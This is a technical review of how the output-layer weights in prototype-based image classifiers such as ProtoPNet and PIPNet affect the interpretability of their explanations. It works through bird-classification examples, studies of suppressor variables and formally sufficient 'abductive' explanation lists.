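$$d_2^2 - d_1^2 < \ln\frac{w_2}{w_1}$$

The larger weight has the same effect as subtracting a constant, 0.48 in this example, from the squared distance to its prototype. The border between the two classes stays flat but moves from the halfway line towards prototype 1. If the prototypes are less than 0.69 apart, the border moves past prototype 1, and even an exact copy of prototype 1 receives the other class. For instance, if the two prototypes have a similarity of 0.7, the copy scores 8.7 for its own class and 9.87 for the wrong one.

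Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of a fish crow that PIPNet misclassified as a common raven. The most similar prototype, a patch of feathers, correctly indicated a crow, but a less similar prototype, a hooked beak, determined the prediction because it had a higher weight. This one error does not show that the weight was bad. A hooked beak may separate ravens from crows better than feathers do, in which case a higher weight on it is reasonable and prevents more errors than it causes.

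A reader who sees the contributions can tell that 8.46 is more than 7.83, so the weight does not mislead them. When weights overemphasize some similarity scores, the explanation "this class, because these prototypes are the most similar" no longer holds. It is still possible to say "this class, because these contributions are the largest", which is roughly how the scoring-sheet comparison presents ProtoPNet, but only if the weights and class scores have a definite meaning.

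### A class score of 30

If similarity scores cannot exceed 1, the highest score a class can reach is the sum of its positive weights. When those weights add up to 31, a class score of 30 means that the input matches nearly all the prototypes that count for the class, but when they add up to 300, the same score means a faint resemblance. Two classes in the same network can differ in this way, so equal scores do not always mean equal resemblance.

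Most networks convert class scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which depends only on the differences between class scores. With two classes, scores of 30 and 29 give the first class a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 3 and 2. But if someone multiplies every weight by ten, 3 and 2 become 30 and 20, and the probability rises to 99.995%. The input is no closer to any prototype than before, and the winner is the same.

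Ordinary training tends to enlarge the weights in this way. The usual loss, cross-entropy, falls as the probability the model assigns to the correct class rises. Once a set of weights classifies every training example correctly, multiplying them by a number above 1 lowers the loss further, so no finite set of weights is best. The size of a class score then depends partly on when training stopped or on how strongly the designer discouraged large weights.

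### Weights that can change while every prediction stays the same

In each of the next two faults, classifiers with different weights give the same answer with the same probability for every input.

One of them arises when the similarity score is an unnormalised dot product, $s_k = p_k \cdot f(x)$, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Doubling all the coordinates of a prototype doubles its score for every input, and halving its weights undoes the effect:

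$$\frac{w_{ck}}{2}\,(2p_k)\cdot f(x) = w_{ck}\; p_k\cdot f(x)$$

Suppose two prototypes have similarity scores of 4 and 3, each with a weight of 2, so they contribute 8 and 6 to the output. If we double the second prototype's length and halve its weight, its score rises to 6 and its contribution stays the same, but it is now the "most similar" prototype. When scores scale with prototype length, we can't meaningfully ask whether a weaker resemblance outweighed a stronger one unless the lengths are fixed.

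Similarity functions with a fixed form do not have this freedom. Doubling $e^{-d^2}$ everywhere would require a score of 2 where the input coincides with the prototype, and moving the prototype cannot produce that score. Saralajew and colleagues likewise require their classifier's similarity function to stay between 0 and 1 and to reach 1 at the prototype. ProtoPNet's logarithmic score also has a fixed form and peaks at the same value for every prototype. Of the networks Saralajew and colleagues reviewed, they list TesNet (2021) as using a dot product. A designer can remove the ambiguity from a dot product by giving every prototype a length of 1.

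The other equivalence affects every similarity function. Add the same number t to one prototype's weights for all classes. Each class score changes by the same amount,

$$z_c' = z_c + t\,s_k$$

so the differences between class scores, and with them all the softmax probabilities, stay as they were. Adding 0.5 to all of ProtoPNet's starting weights turns 1 and −0.5 into 1.5 and 0. For the four-pixel image from the first example, the class scores change from 0.77 and −0.18 to 1.36 and 0.41. The difference is 0.95 in both cases, and the probability of "column" is 72%.

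The same prediction gets a different explanation under each set of weights. With the first set, resemblance to the column prototype contributes −0.45 to "row", so a reader will conclude that it counts against that class. With the second set, it contributes nothing to "row", so the reader will conclude that it is irrelevant. Both explanations are faithful, because each set of weights produces the stated class scores.

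Chen and colleagues start the wrong-class weights at −0.5 so that, during training, the probability of the right species falls if part of an image comes too close to a prototype of the wrong one. Starting weights of 1.5 for a prototype's own species and 0 for the others would have the same effect, because raising a rival's score also lowers the right species' probability. The loss depends on the weights only through the probabilities, so the network would learn the same prototypes from either starting point. A later training step pushes the wrong-class weights towards 0, because Chen and colleagues want the network to depend less on arguments of the form "it is this species because it is not that one". At the starting values, adding 0.5 to every weight makes the wrong-class weights 0 without changing any prediction.

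Even the order of the contributions within one class is arbitrary. Suppose two prototypes with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 have weights of 2 and 1 for class A, and so contribute 1.8 and 0.8. Adding 2 to the second prototype's weights for every class leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, but it raises that prototype's contribution to A to 2.4, above the first prototype's 1.8.

The difference between a prototype's weights for two classes stays the same, because the added number cancels. A reader can safely say that the column prototype favours "column" over "row" by 1.5 × 0.905, or 1.36. The sound way to read a linear layer with a softmax is therefore to compare the winning class with one other class at a time. A network for 200 species requires up to 199 comparisons, although the runner-up is often the only other class of interest.

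### Prototypes with nearly equal scores

Comparing classes in pairs does not help when two prototypes almost always receive similar scores. Suppose both count only for class A, and compare the weights (1, 1) with (5, −3):

$$5s_1 - 3s_2 = (s_1 + s_2) + 4\,(s_1 - s_2)$$

If two prototypes have similarity scores of 0.80 and 0.79, weights of 1 and 1 give class A a total of 1.59, and weights of 5 and −3 give it 1.63. These totals will rarely lead to different decisions. But the prototypes contribute 0.80 and 0.79 under the first set of weights and 4.00 and −2.37 under the second, so the second prototype is evidence for A in the first case and strong evidence against it in the second.

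The two sets of weights give similar totals only when the two scores are close. With scores of 0.80 and 0.30, the totals are 1.10 and 3.10. If the scores are close in most training images, training may settle on either set, and a later image whose scores differ can then receive a different class depending on which set was learned. Unconstrained weights can therefore reduce accuracy as well as readability.

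Prototype networks are likely to contain near-duplicate prototypes. In examples from Chen and colleagues, the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay are all wings of that species, and the three nearest to a photograph of a cardinal are all heads. When Saralajew and colleagues trained very large shallow models, several prototypes often converged to the same point. Prototypes at the same point have identical scores under a shared similarity function, so only the sum of their weights affects the result.

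Statisticians know this problem from additive models, which predict by adding up one term per input. A linear output layer is an additive model whose inputs are the similarity scores. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated data in which a variable X₅ was the square of another, X₃, plus a little noise. The target depended directly on X₁, X₅ and X₆. A model that used those three variables had a test error of 0.528, and one with X₃ in place of X₅ had an error of 0.539, with a spread of about 0.01 between runs in both cases. The two models predict almost equally well, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them about which variables matter. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several such models instead of one.

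### Large weights on prototypes that carry no information

A prototype can also receive a large weight even if its score alone does not distinguish the classes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings and then use the weights to identify the relevant regions. In its simplest example, one channel records the brain signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second channel contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large as the first's.

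The same can happen with prototypes. Suppose the score for a sparrow's head rises when the bird is a sparrow and when the photograph is sharp, while the score for a bare twig rises only with sharpness. A weight of −1 on the twig score corrects for sharpness, but a reader may take it to mean that sparrows avoid twigs.

The misleading weight need not be negative, nor the smaller of the two. Haufe and colleagues constructed a second example with two classes and two channels. Channel 1 alone correlates with the class at 0.83 and channel 2 at 0.04, but the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, both with the same sign, and reaches a correlation of 0.92. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a general formula for cases of this kind, from which the ratio of the weights follows:

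$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,r\,\frac{n_1}{n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two channels, and r is the correlation between the two noises. In the second example, r is about −0.77 and the noise in channel 1 is 2.6 times as strong as in channel 2, so the ratio is 2. The ratio has no upper limit, because the less noise the uninformative channel has, the more weight the classifier must give it to cancel the noise in the other channel.

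Standard explanation software does not solve the problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for scoring how much each input matters, among the methods that assign importance to uninformative inputs. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), methods based on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, return the weights themselves when the model is linear.

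Haufe and colleagues found a conversion that works for linear models. For a single output, it replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together across the data. In the heartbeat example, the second channel gets exactly 0 if the heartbeat is unrelated to the signal. The original weights can be read this way only if the inputs are uncorrelated. Similarity scores are usually correlated, because one network computes all of them from the same image.

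It is less clear how often such weights cause problems in practice. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected that the examples by Haufe and colleagues have unusually weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting patient, added an artificial signal to some of them, and trained two kinds of linear classifier to detect it. Electrodes without the signal received misleadingly high ranks only when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and even then they rarely reached the top ten. But they also concede that it is hard to tell whether a given real problem avoids this error. If their result carries over to prototypes, the weight of a prototype that resembles one species far more than any other should be fairly trustworthy, and the doubtful weights would be those for species that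 hardly differ.

The criticism by Haufe and colleagues also applies only partly to prototype networks, because it concerns what we can learn about the data from the weights. Someone who asks why a network gave this photograph this class wants to know what the network computed. The weight of −1 on the twig is correct for that purpose, because the twig score did lower the total. The criticism applies when a reader also takes a large weight as a sign that the prototype is typical of the class, as the phrase "this looks like that" encourages people to do.

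### What penalties and sign constraints repair

Designers commonly restrain output weights either by adding a training-loss penalty that grows with the size of the weights or by forbidding negative weights.

| Fault | Penalty on all weights | No negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker resemblance outweighs the closest prototype | Remains | Remains |
| Class scores have no common ceiling | Weights stay finite, but ceilings still differ | Remains |
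| The scale of a dot product is arbitrary | Remains | Remains |
| Adding a number to one prototype's weights changes no prediction | Largely removed | Remains |
| Nearly equal scores allow weights of opposite sign | Discouraged | Removed, but the split stays arbitrary |
| Uninformative prototypes receive large weights | Reduced | Remains in some cases |

PIPNet, the source of the values 8.7 and 14.1, forbids negative weights. In a network that applies a softmax directly to its class scores, this constraint does not restrict the predictions. Subtracting each prototype's lowest weight from all of that prototype's weights removes any negative weights from an unconstrained layer without changing any probability. The constraint does rule out the pair (5, −3), but it still allows (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so it doesn't settle which of two near-duplicate prototypes matters.

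The form of the penalty determines which of several equivalent sets of weights the fit selects. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is smallest when each prototype's weights average 0 across the classes. Any prototype that helps to tell classes apart must then have some negative weights, whatever the data. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute values, it is smallest when the weights have a median of 0, so typically most classes can have a weight of exactly 0. The squared penalty divides the weight evenly between two identical prototypes, giving (1, 1), while the absolute penalty is the same for (1, 1) and (2, 0). When two inputs are almost equally informative, the fit may select one and drop the other, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warn in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. They add that the data and the penalty together determine the weights, so a reader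 cannot attribute a zero to the data alone.

If the similarity scores are dot products, penalizing the output weights can lead training to make the prototypes longer and the weights smaller, which reduces the penalty but leaves the contributions unchanged.

Haufe and colleagues measured how much penalties help against noise-cancelling weights, using 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels and known signal locations. The correlation between the weights and the signal's true location was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with the absolute penalty and 0.76 with the squared one. All three sets of weights were large in a corner of the grid that contained no signal. Converting the weights to covariances raised the correlation to at least 0.96 in every case.

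ProtoPNet's penalty is narrower than any of these because it applies only to the weights that connect a prototype to the wrong classes. Two prototypes that show nearly identical heads of the same sparrow can have weights of 5 and −3 for their own species without being penalized. The penalty also doesn't stop one species' own-class weights from growing larger than another's.

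## Output weights found in trained prototype networks

How much output weights harm interpretability in practice depends on their trained values. Two designs have shaped most later prototype networks. ProtoPNet (preprint 2018, conference paper 2019) allows weights of either sign, while PIPNet (2023, also written PIP-Net) forbids negative ones.

### ProtoPNet: prototypes first, weights last

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages, which they can repeat. In the first, they hold the output weights at their starting values of 1 and −0.5 while the convolutional layers and the prototypes learn. For each training image, the loss is

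$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_1 d_1^2 - \lambda_2 d_2^2$$

where $d_1$ is the smallest distance from any patch of the image to a prototype of the correct class, $d_2$ is the smallest distance to a prototype of any other class, and the two λs set how much each term counts. GLVQ compares the same two distances. ProtoPNet's first stage therefore already favours a latent space in which the nearest prototype has the right label, although the network does not decide by that rule.

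The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of its class, so a person can look at the patch. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement cannot change a correct and sufficiently confident prediction if the prototypes move only a little. But they assume output weights of exactly 1 and 0, and the trained network's weights only approximate those values.

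In the third stage, they freeze everything except the output weights and minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{cross-entropy}_i + \lambda \sum_{c}\ \sum_{k \text{ not of class } c} |w_{ck}|$$

With the similarity scores frozen, optimizing the output weights is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Chen and colleagues report that this stage improves accuracy. Since the scores stay the same, only the weights can change a decision at this stage.

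They print the resulting arithmetic for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The first row concerns the bird's head:

$$6.499 \times 1.180 = 7.669$$

The first number is the similarity score, the second the output weight and the third the contribution, which Chen and colleagues call points. The next two rows contribute 4.950 and 4.310, and the total for the red-bellied woodpecker is 32.736. The total for the red-cockaded woodpecker is 16.886, so the network correctly classifies the bird as red-bellied.

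The six weights printed for the two species lie between 1.046 and 1.180. With these weights, a prototype with a lower similarity score can contribute more than one with a higher score only if the lower score is within about 11% of the higher one. For both species, the printed rows have the same order by contribution as by similarity, so the example shows no overemphasis. However, it is one photograph chosen to illustrate the method.

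### Signs and zeros in retrained networks

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) retrained ProtoPNet and PIPNet, among others, on four image collections and treated any weight within 0.001 of zero as zero.

| Images | ProtoPNet: weights at zero | ProtoPNet: negative weights per positive weight | PIPNet: weights at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
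| CUB, 200 bird species | 99.3% | 0.25 | 99.3% |
| Stanford Cars, 196 models | 99.4% | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| NICO, 10 kinds of animal | 60.3% | 0.46 | 98.9% |
| AWA2, 49 visible attributes of animals | 18.3% | 0.95 | 98.7% |

On the bird dataset, about 2,800 of ProtoPNet's 400,000 weights are nonzero, and roughly one in five of those is negative. On AWA2, where the network predicts an animal's attributes instead of a single class, more than four-fifths of the weights are nonzero, and nearly half of those are negative. The penalty on wrong-class weights thus works fairly well on birds and cars, which Chen and colleagues designed it for, and poorly on the other two datasets.

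Schlinge and colleagues started the wrong-class weights at 0 instead of the original −0.5, because they could not otherwise get most of them close to zero. The last stage of training is a convex problem, so the lowest reachable loss does not depend on the starting point. A likely explanation is that this stage usually stops before it reaches the minimum. If so, some negative weights in a trained ProtoPNet are left over from the start and do not reflect anything in the data. Their networks were 5 to 10 points less accurate on birds and cars than the original ones, so the weights of a better-trained ProtoPNet may look different.

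Schlinge and colleagues also tried removing prototypes that did not clearly belong to one class, which Chen and colleagues had found to be mostly patches of background. Accuracy on the bird images fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that these prototypes still contribute significantly to the decision, but the drop is smaller than the variation between their training runs.

### PIPNet: a scoring sheet without minus points

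*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) proposed a network that stores no prototype vectors. The network turns the image into a grid of patches, as ProtoPNet does, but treats each channel of the grid as a prototype. A softmax across the channels gives every patch a probability of belonging to each prototype. A prototype's highest probability in any patch is its presence score, which lies between 0 and 1 and serves as its similarity score. The prototypes have no class labels. The network first trains without species names, learning to assign the same prototypes to two altered versions of the same picture.

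The output layer multiplies the presence scores by non-negative weights and adds up the products. Nauta and colleagues describe it as a scoring sheet in which each relevant part found in the picture adds points and none subtracts them. A picture without any familiar part scores near 0 for every class, so the network can return no prediction.

During training, they do not apply the softmax directly to the class scores. They first convert each class score $z_c$ into $\log(z_c^2+1)$. Because the softmax takes exponentials, the logarithm cancels, and the probability of class c becomes

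$$p_c = \frac{z_c^2+1}{\sum_j (z_j^2+1)}$$

So many weights end up at zero because of this formula. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, three classes score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. An ordinary softmax gives the second class 98.3%, so lowering the other two scores would barely raise it. This formula gives the second class only 84.6%, and lowering the other two scores to 0 would raise that to 95.6%. Training therefore keeps reducing weights that raise the scores of the wrong classes. In the version of PIPNet with 768 possible prototypes, about 1,100 of the 153,600 weights for the bird species are still nonzero after training, an average of between five and six per species.

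The same formula favors large weights for the right class. With 200 species, if the other 199 score 0, a class score of 8.7 gives a probability of 28%, and a score of 14.1 gives 50%. A presence score cannot exceed 1, so the network needs larger weights or more prototypes to reach higher probabilities.

The formula also makes a weight of 0 less arbitrary than it is in an ordinary softmax. Adding the same number to one prototype's weights for all classes would still leave the winner unchanged, but it would change the training probabilities and give every class points whenever that prototype appeared. After training, Nauta and colleagues drop the logarithm and report the plain sums. The winner stays the same because $\log(z^2+1)$ rises with z when z is not negative.

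Researchers tested whether low total scores reveal unfamiliar pictures by setting thresholds that accept 95% of familiar ones. A network trained on cats and dogs then accepted only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs, so a score near 0 is evidence that a picture is unfamiliar. But they set a separate threshold for each class, a sensible precaution if the same score can mean different things for different classes.

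### Two jays, a crow and two tanagers

Saralajew and colleagues examined the weights of a PIPNet trained on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. The average weight was 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. These averages presumably exclude zero weights, since more than 99% of the weights are zero. Across the many species they plotted, both the average and the spread of the weights differed widely. They conclude that PIPNet overemphasizes small similarity values.

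The average weight is 14.1 for blue jay prototypes and 8.7 for green jay prototypes. At those weights, a blue jay prototype with a presence score of 0.62 adds as many points as a green jay prototype that is fully present. This does not show that the blue jay has an advantage overall, because the total also depends on how many prototypes each species has. For example, three prototypes with a weight of 14.1 can add at most 42.3 points, while five with a weight of 8.7 can add 43.5. A species with few distinctive parts may need large weights to reach a similar total. Its advantage would appear mainly in photographs that show only some of each bird's parts.

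Their first example of a mistake is a fish crow that PIPNet classified as a common raven. Ravens have hooked beaks and larger feathers than crows. The feather prototype had the higher similarity score, but the hooked-beak prototype contributed more to the output. If the higher similarity score had decided the class, PIPNet would have been right.

In the second example, the error came from the weights on a shared prototype rather than from a weaker resemblance beating a stronger one. Scarlet and summer tanagers have similarly coloured heads but differently coloured wings. Saralajew and colleagues report that PIPNet misclassified a photograph because a prototype shared by both species counted more for the scarlet tanager. If a shared prototype has a presence score of s and weights of $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the two species, it contributes $w_1 s$ to one and $w_2 s$ to the other, so it favours the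 species with the larger weight however closely the bird resembles it.

Saralajew and colleagues blame the combination of forced sparsity and unequal weights, and expect that weights constrained to act as probabilities would have led to a tie. A tie would have shown the user that the network could not separate the two species, though it would not have identified the bird either.

These two photographs show that the problem occurs, but not how often. Nauta and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.3% on CUB, which leaves roughly 900 errors among about 5,800 test photographs. The problem's frequency is the share of all test photographs, including correctly classified ones, for which the most similar prototype points to a different class from the prediction. No one appears to have published this figure for ProtoPNet or PIPNet. Saralajew and colleagues write that the field still lacks quantitative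 ways to assess interpretations.

Disagreements would be simple to count in ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have class labels. I expect them to be fairly rare, because the first training stage pulls each image towards a prototype of its own class and the printed weights are nearly equal.

PIPNet's prototypes have no class labels, so a researcher would first have to assign each prototype to a class, for instance the class for which it has the largest weight.

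Near-ties also complicate the count. Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, colour, sharpness and compression of test photographs and tracked the five most similar prototypes in each. In PIPNet, the order of the prototypes changed more than their scores did, which suggests the top scores are nearly equal. The output layer sometimes magnified these small differences, although the predicted class stayed relatively stable. If two presence scores are 0.97 and 0.95, the difference means little, and it is reasonable for the weights to determine the class. A useful count would therefore also report the gap between the scores.

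### The case for adding up points

Defenders of the linear output layer can accept these observations and still call it interpretable, because the contributions are the actual terms that add up to the class score, not estimates of them. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) makes this argument for a network that distinguishes male from female gazelles. The network's weights cannot be negative and it has no bias term, so each class score is an exact sum of supporting evidence.

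With exact sums, a reader can calculate how the result would change without a given piece of evidence. If the woodpecker's head had not matched at all, the total for the red-bellied species would have been 32.736 − 7.669, or 25.067. This is still well above the other species' total of 16.886, so the head did not decide the answer, provided that its prototype has almost no weight for the other species. A nearest-prototype explanation identifies the winner and the runner-up but does not show how much support the remaining prototypes would have given.

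Because each class score is a sum, networks can also be combined by adding their scores. Chen and colleagues did this with three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped bird photographs, compared with 78% to 80% for single networks of those three types. The combined score is still a weighted sum of similarity scores, but with more terms.

The fish crow example supports the defence of linear weights, because a reader who ranks prototypes by contribution instead of similarity finds the hooked beak at the top of the raven's list and correctly identifies it as the cause of the error. Saralajew and colleagues could diagnose the mistake because the layer keeps similarity and weight separate and both can be inspected. The weights mislead only a reader who assumes that the most similar prototype must have determined the class.

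### What a reader of the points still lacks

That reader can see how the total was calculated but cannot judge whether the weights are right. Each contribution is a similarity score multiplied by a weight, and only the score can be checked against the pictures. Anyone can compare the crow's beak with the beak in the prototype and dispute the score, but neither picture shows whether a hooked beak should be weighted 14.1 or 8.7. To judge the weight, the reader would need to know how often hooked beaks occur in each species, which other prototypes the network has, and how training balanced them.

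The points also have no fixed unit, so the woodpecker's 7.669 points matter only relative to what the other species receive. The three printed rows account for just 16.929 of the 32.736 points. The remaining 15.807 come from rows that the example omits, and are almost as much as the other woodpecker's entire score.

Many explanations select prototypes by similarity or weight rather than by contribution. According to *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025), ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing the prototypes with the highest similarity scores. Schlinge and colleagues likewise evaluate the five most similar prototypes because users normally see only a few. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) describes another method for PIPNet, which shows the prototypes whose weight for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. For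 the fish crow, a list ordered by similarity would put the feathers first, although the beak decided the answer. The defence therefore depends on software that displays the contributions, including those for the rival class.

### Networks from 2025 and 2026

Most recent designs keep the final layer. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes the usual last step of these networks as a linear layer that gives each prototype a weight for each class, regardless of how the network computes similarity. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), which is about letting users edit trained networks, also keeps a final layer that turns similarity scores into class scores and then applies a softmax.

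*PiPViT* (2025) adapts PIPNet to retinal scans. It keeps the sparse, non-negative weights but replaces the square in the training formula with a higher power, to favour strongly present prototypes over weak ones. However, the power applies to the class total, so one strong prototype has the same effect as several weak ones that add up to the same score. For the three scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, a fourth power would raise the highest-scoring class's probability from 84.6% to 98.7%, slightly above what the ordinary softmax gives, which Nauta and colleagues wanted to avoid. If PiPViT otherwise trains as PIPNet does, a higher power may therefore weaken the pressure to remove unnecessary weights.

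Michalski and colleagues let users correct PIPNet's prototypes. When a user finds that one prototype mixes two things, such as throats and heads, the program copies the prototype and its output weights, then trains the two copies to respond to different patches. It then replaces the copied weights with random values drawn from a distribution that matches the layer's other weights, and trains them for one pass through the data, so the user decides what the two prototypes show but doesn't set their output weights.

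*ProtoSolo* (2025) changes the decision rule so that one prototype is enough to classify an image, on the grounds that explanations with many prototypes take readers too much effort to understand.

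## How many similarity scores a reader needs before the decision follows

An explanation that shows ten prototypes out of 2,000 leaves out 1,990 similarity scores that also count towards the class. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* proposes a strict test, under which a list of prototypes explains a decision only if every input that fits the list gets the same class. A list that passes is a sufficient explanation, which the paper calls an "abductive latent explanation".

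An input fits a list if it has the stated score for every listed prototype and no unlisted prototype scores higher than the lowest score on the list. Readers rely on the second condition, usually without noticing, whenever software presents a list as "the most similar prototypes".

### Two penguins with the same best match

The paper illustrates the test with an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes.

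| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, image 1 | Score, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For image 1, the class scores are

$$\text{emperor: } 10 + 30 + 7 = 47, \qquad \text{royal: } 5 + 80 + 30 = 115$$

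so the network answers "royal penguin". If the software shows only the most similar prototype, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8.

That explanation also fits image 2. The royal's beak again scores 8, and nothing scores higher. But the emperor's beak and neck patch now score 6 and 7, which raises the emperor's total to 60 + 70 + 7 = 137. The royal's total is still 115, so the network classifies the image as an emperor penguin. The top prototype and its score are the same in both images, but the predicted class differs, so a list with only that prototype fails the test.

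Ranking the prototypes by contribution instead of similarity does not help here. The royal's beak contributes 80 points in both images, more than any other prototype, even though the emperor wins in image 2.

### Adding prototypes until no other class can win

To find a list that passes, the paper's algorithm starts with the highest similarity score and adds the next highest one at a time. After each addition, it works out the worst case for the predicted class. Every unlisted prototype can score anything from 0 up to the lowest listed score, t. The worst case gives t to each unlisted prototype that favours the rival class and 0 to each one that favours the predicted class. For a list E, a predicted class c and a rival r, and with no bias term, the rival cannot win if

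$$\sum_{k\in E}(w_{rk}-w_{ck})\,s_k \;+\; t\sum_{k\notin E}\max(0,\;w_{rk}-w_{ck}) \;<\; 0$$

For image 1, the list starts with the royal's beak at 8, so t is 8. In the worst case, the emperor's beak, the neck patch and the black back also score 8, and the crests score 0. The emperor then gets 80 + 80 + 56 = 216 points and the royal gets 80 + 40 = 120, so the emperor could still win.

The next highest score is the neck patch at 3, which lowers t to 3. The emperor can then get at most 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points, while the royal gets 80 + 15 = 95. The emperor can no longer win, so the algorithm stops after using two of the five prototypes.

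The finished explanation is that the royal's beak scored 8, the emperor's neck patch scored 3 and nothing else scored above 3. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, the losing class. It is listed because its low score, together with the fact that no unlisted prototype scored higher, limits how many points the emperor can have. A reader who takes every listed prototype as a reason for "royal penguin" will misunderstand the explanation.

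To explain a weighted sum, a list of scores has to rule out evidence for the other classes as well as report evidence for the predicted one. Suppose the reader knows that the royal's beak scored 8 and the crests scored 2, but knows only that the other scores are at most 8. The royal then has at least 110 points, but the emperor could have as many as 216, so the reader can't tell which class won.

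With more than two classes, the algorithm repeats the check for every rival class and stops when none can win. Adding an entry to the list can only narrow the range of possible scores, so a rival stays ruled out once the algorithm has excluded it. If prototypes are added in order of similarity, the first list that passes is therefore the shortest one this check can certify.

The formula uses only differences between weights, so adding the same number to one prototype's weights for all classes does not change the length of the list. This addition does not change any prediction either, but it can change the order of the contributions. In this respect, list length is a better measure of a linear output layer than the contributions.

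### List lengths in trained ProtoPNets

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* applies the algorithm to ProtoPNets that started with ten prototypes per class and were trained on seven image collections. The table gives the average number of similarity scores needed.

| Images | Classes | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, birds | 200 | 217 | 352 | 239 |
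| Stanford Cars | 196 | 12 | 141 | 25 |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 194 | 526 | 288 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 100 | 868 | 941 | 897 |
| Oxford Pets, cats and dogs | 37 | 68 | 123 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 10 | 37 | 62 | 41 |
| MNIST, digits | 10 | 9 | none in the sample | 9 |

For CIFAR-100, the average list includes about nine-tenths of the network's 1,000 prototypes. The paper concludes that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading for these networks. The averages alone do not support "nearly all", because correct predictions on cars needed 12 scores on average, and many of them may have needed fewer than ten. The evidence for birds is stronger. In *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues examined a less accurate ProtoPNet for CUB, which needed 427 scores on average, and found that ten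 were never enough.

Wrong predictions need longer lists, probably because the winning class is usually only slightly ahead, so even small unlisted scores could let another class overtake it. A reader therefore gets the longest explanation when the network is most likely to be wrong. The paper suggests using the list's length as a sign of uncertainty. The gap between the two highest class scores might serve the same purpose with less work.

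### Other architectures

In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) ran the same algorithm on five kinds of prototype network. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes. TesNet trains its prototypes not to overlap and compares directions instead of distances. The Gaussian version of ProtoPNet gives each prototype its own distance scale. The table shows the average list length, with the variation between images after the ± sign.

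| Network | CUB birds | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 ± 218 | 199 ± 254 | 99 ± 72 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 ± 211 | 257 ± 237 | 63 ± 34 |
| ProtoPool | 67 ± 44 | training failed | training failed |
| TesNet | 58 ± 156 | 295 ± 166 | about 16 |
| PIPNet | 18 ± 38 | 135 ± 29 | 131 ± 13 |

The figure of 16 for TesNet is converted from a percentage. The network needed 4.4% of its prototypes, and its other results imply that it has ten per class.

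On birds, a reader needs about one-seventeenth as many scores with PIPNet as with ProtoPNet, at a similar accuracy of 83% to 84%. The spread for PIPNet and TesNet is more than twice the average, so a few images with very long lists raise the average, and a typical list is probably shorter.

How the architectures rank depends on the dataset. A reader needs far fewer scores for TesNet than for ProtoPNet on birds but more on flowers, and more for PIPNet than for ProtoPNet on pets. The number also varies between networks with the same architecture. Two ProtoPNets for CUB, both about 84% accurate, required 239 scores in the 2025 paper and 314 in the 2026 paper, so a difference of that size between two architectures is little evidence that one requires fewer scores than the other.

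Soria and colleagues conclude that sparse, non-negative weights make networks easier to explain with a guarantee, and designed a second method for PIPNet that uses such weights. It first lists every prototype with a nonzero weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact score. Each prototype not yet listed could have a presence score of up to 1. The method then repeatedly takes the strongest remaining rival class and lists the prototype whose actual score most reduces that class's highest possible total.

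This method shortens PIPNet's lists to 103 scores on flowers and 30 on pets, but on birds it needs about 216 of the 768 prototypes (28%), compared with 18 for the first method. These lengths are close to the number of classes, which is 102 for flowers, 37 for pets and 200 for birds. A likely reason is that the method has to show, for almost every rival class, that at least one of that class's parts is missing from the picture. Most of the list would then consist of parts the network did not find.

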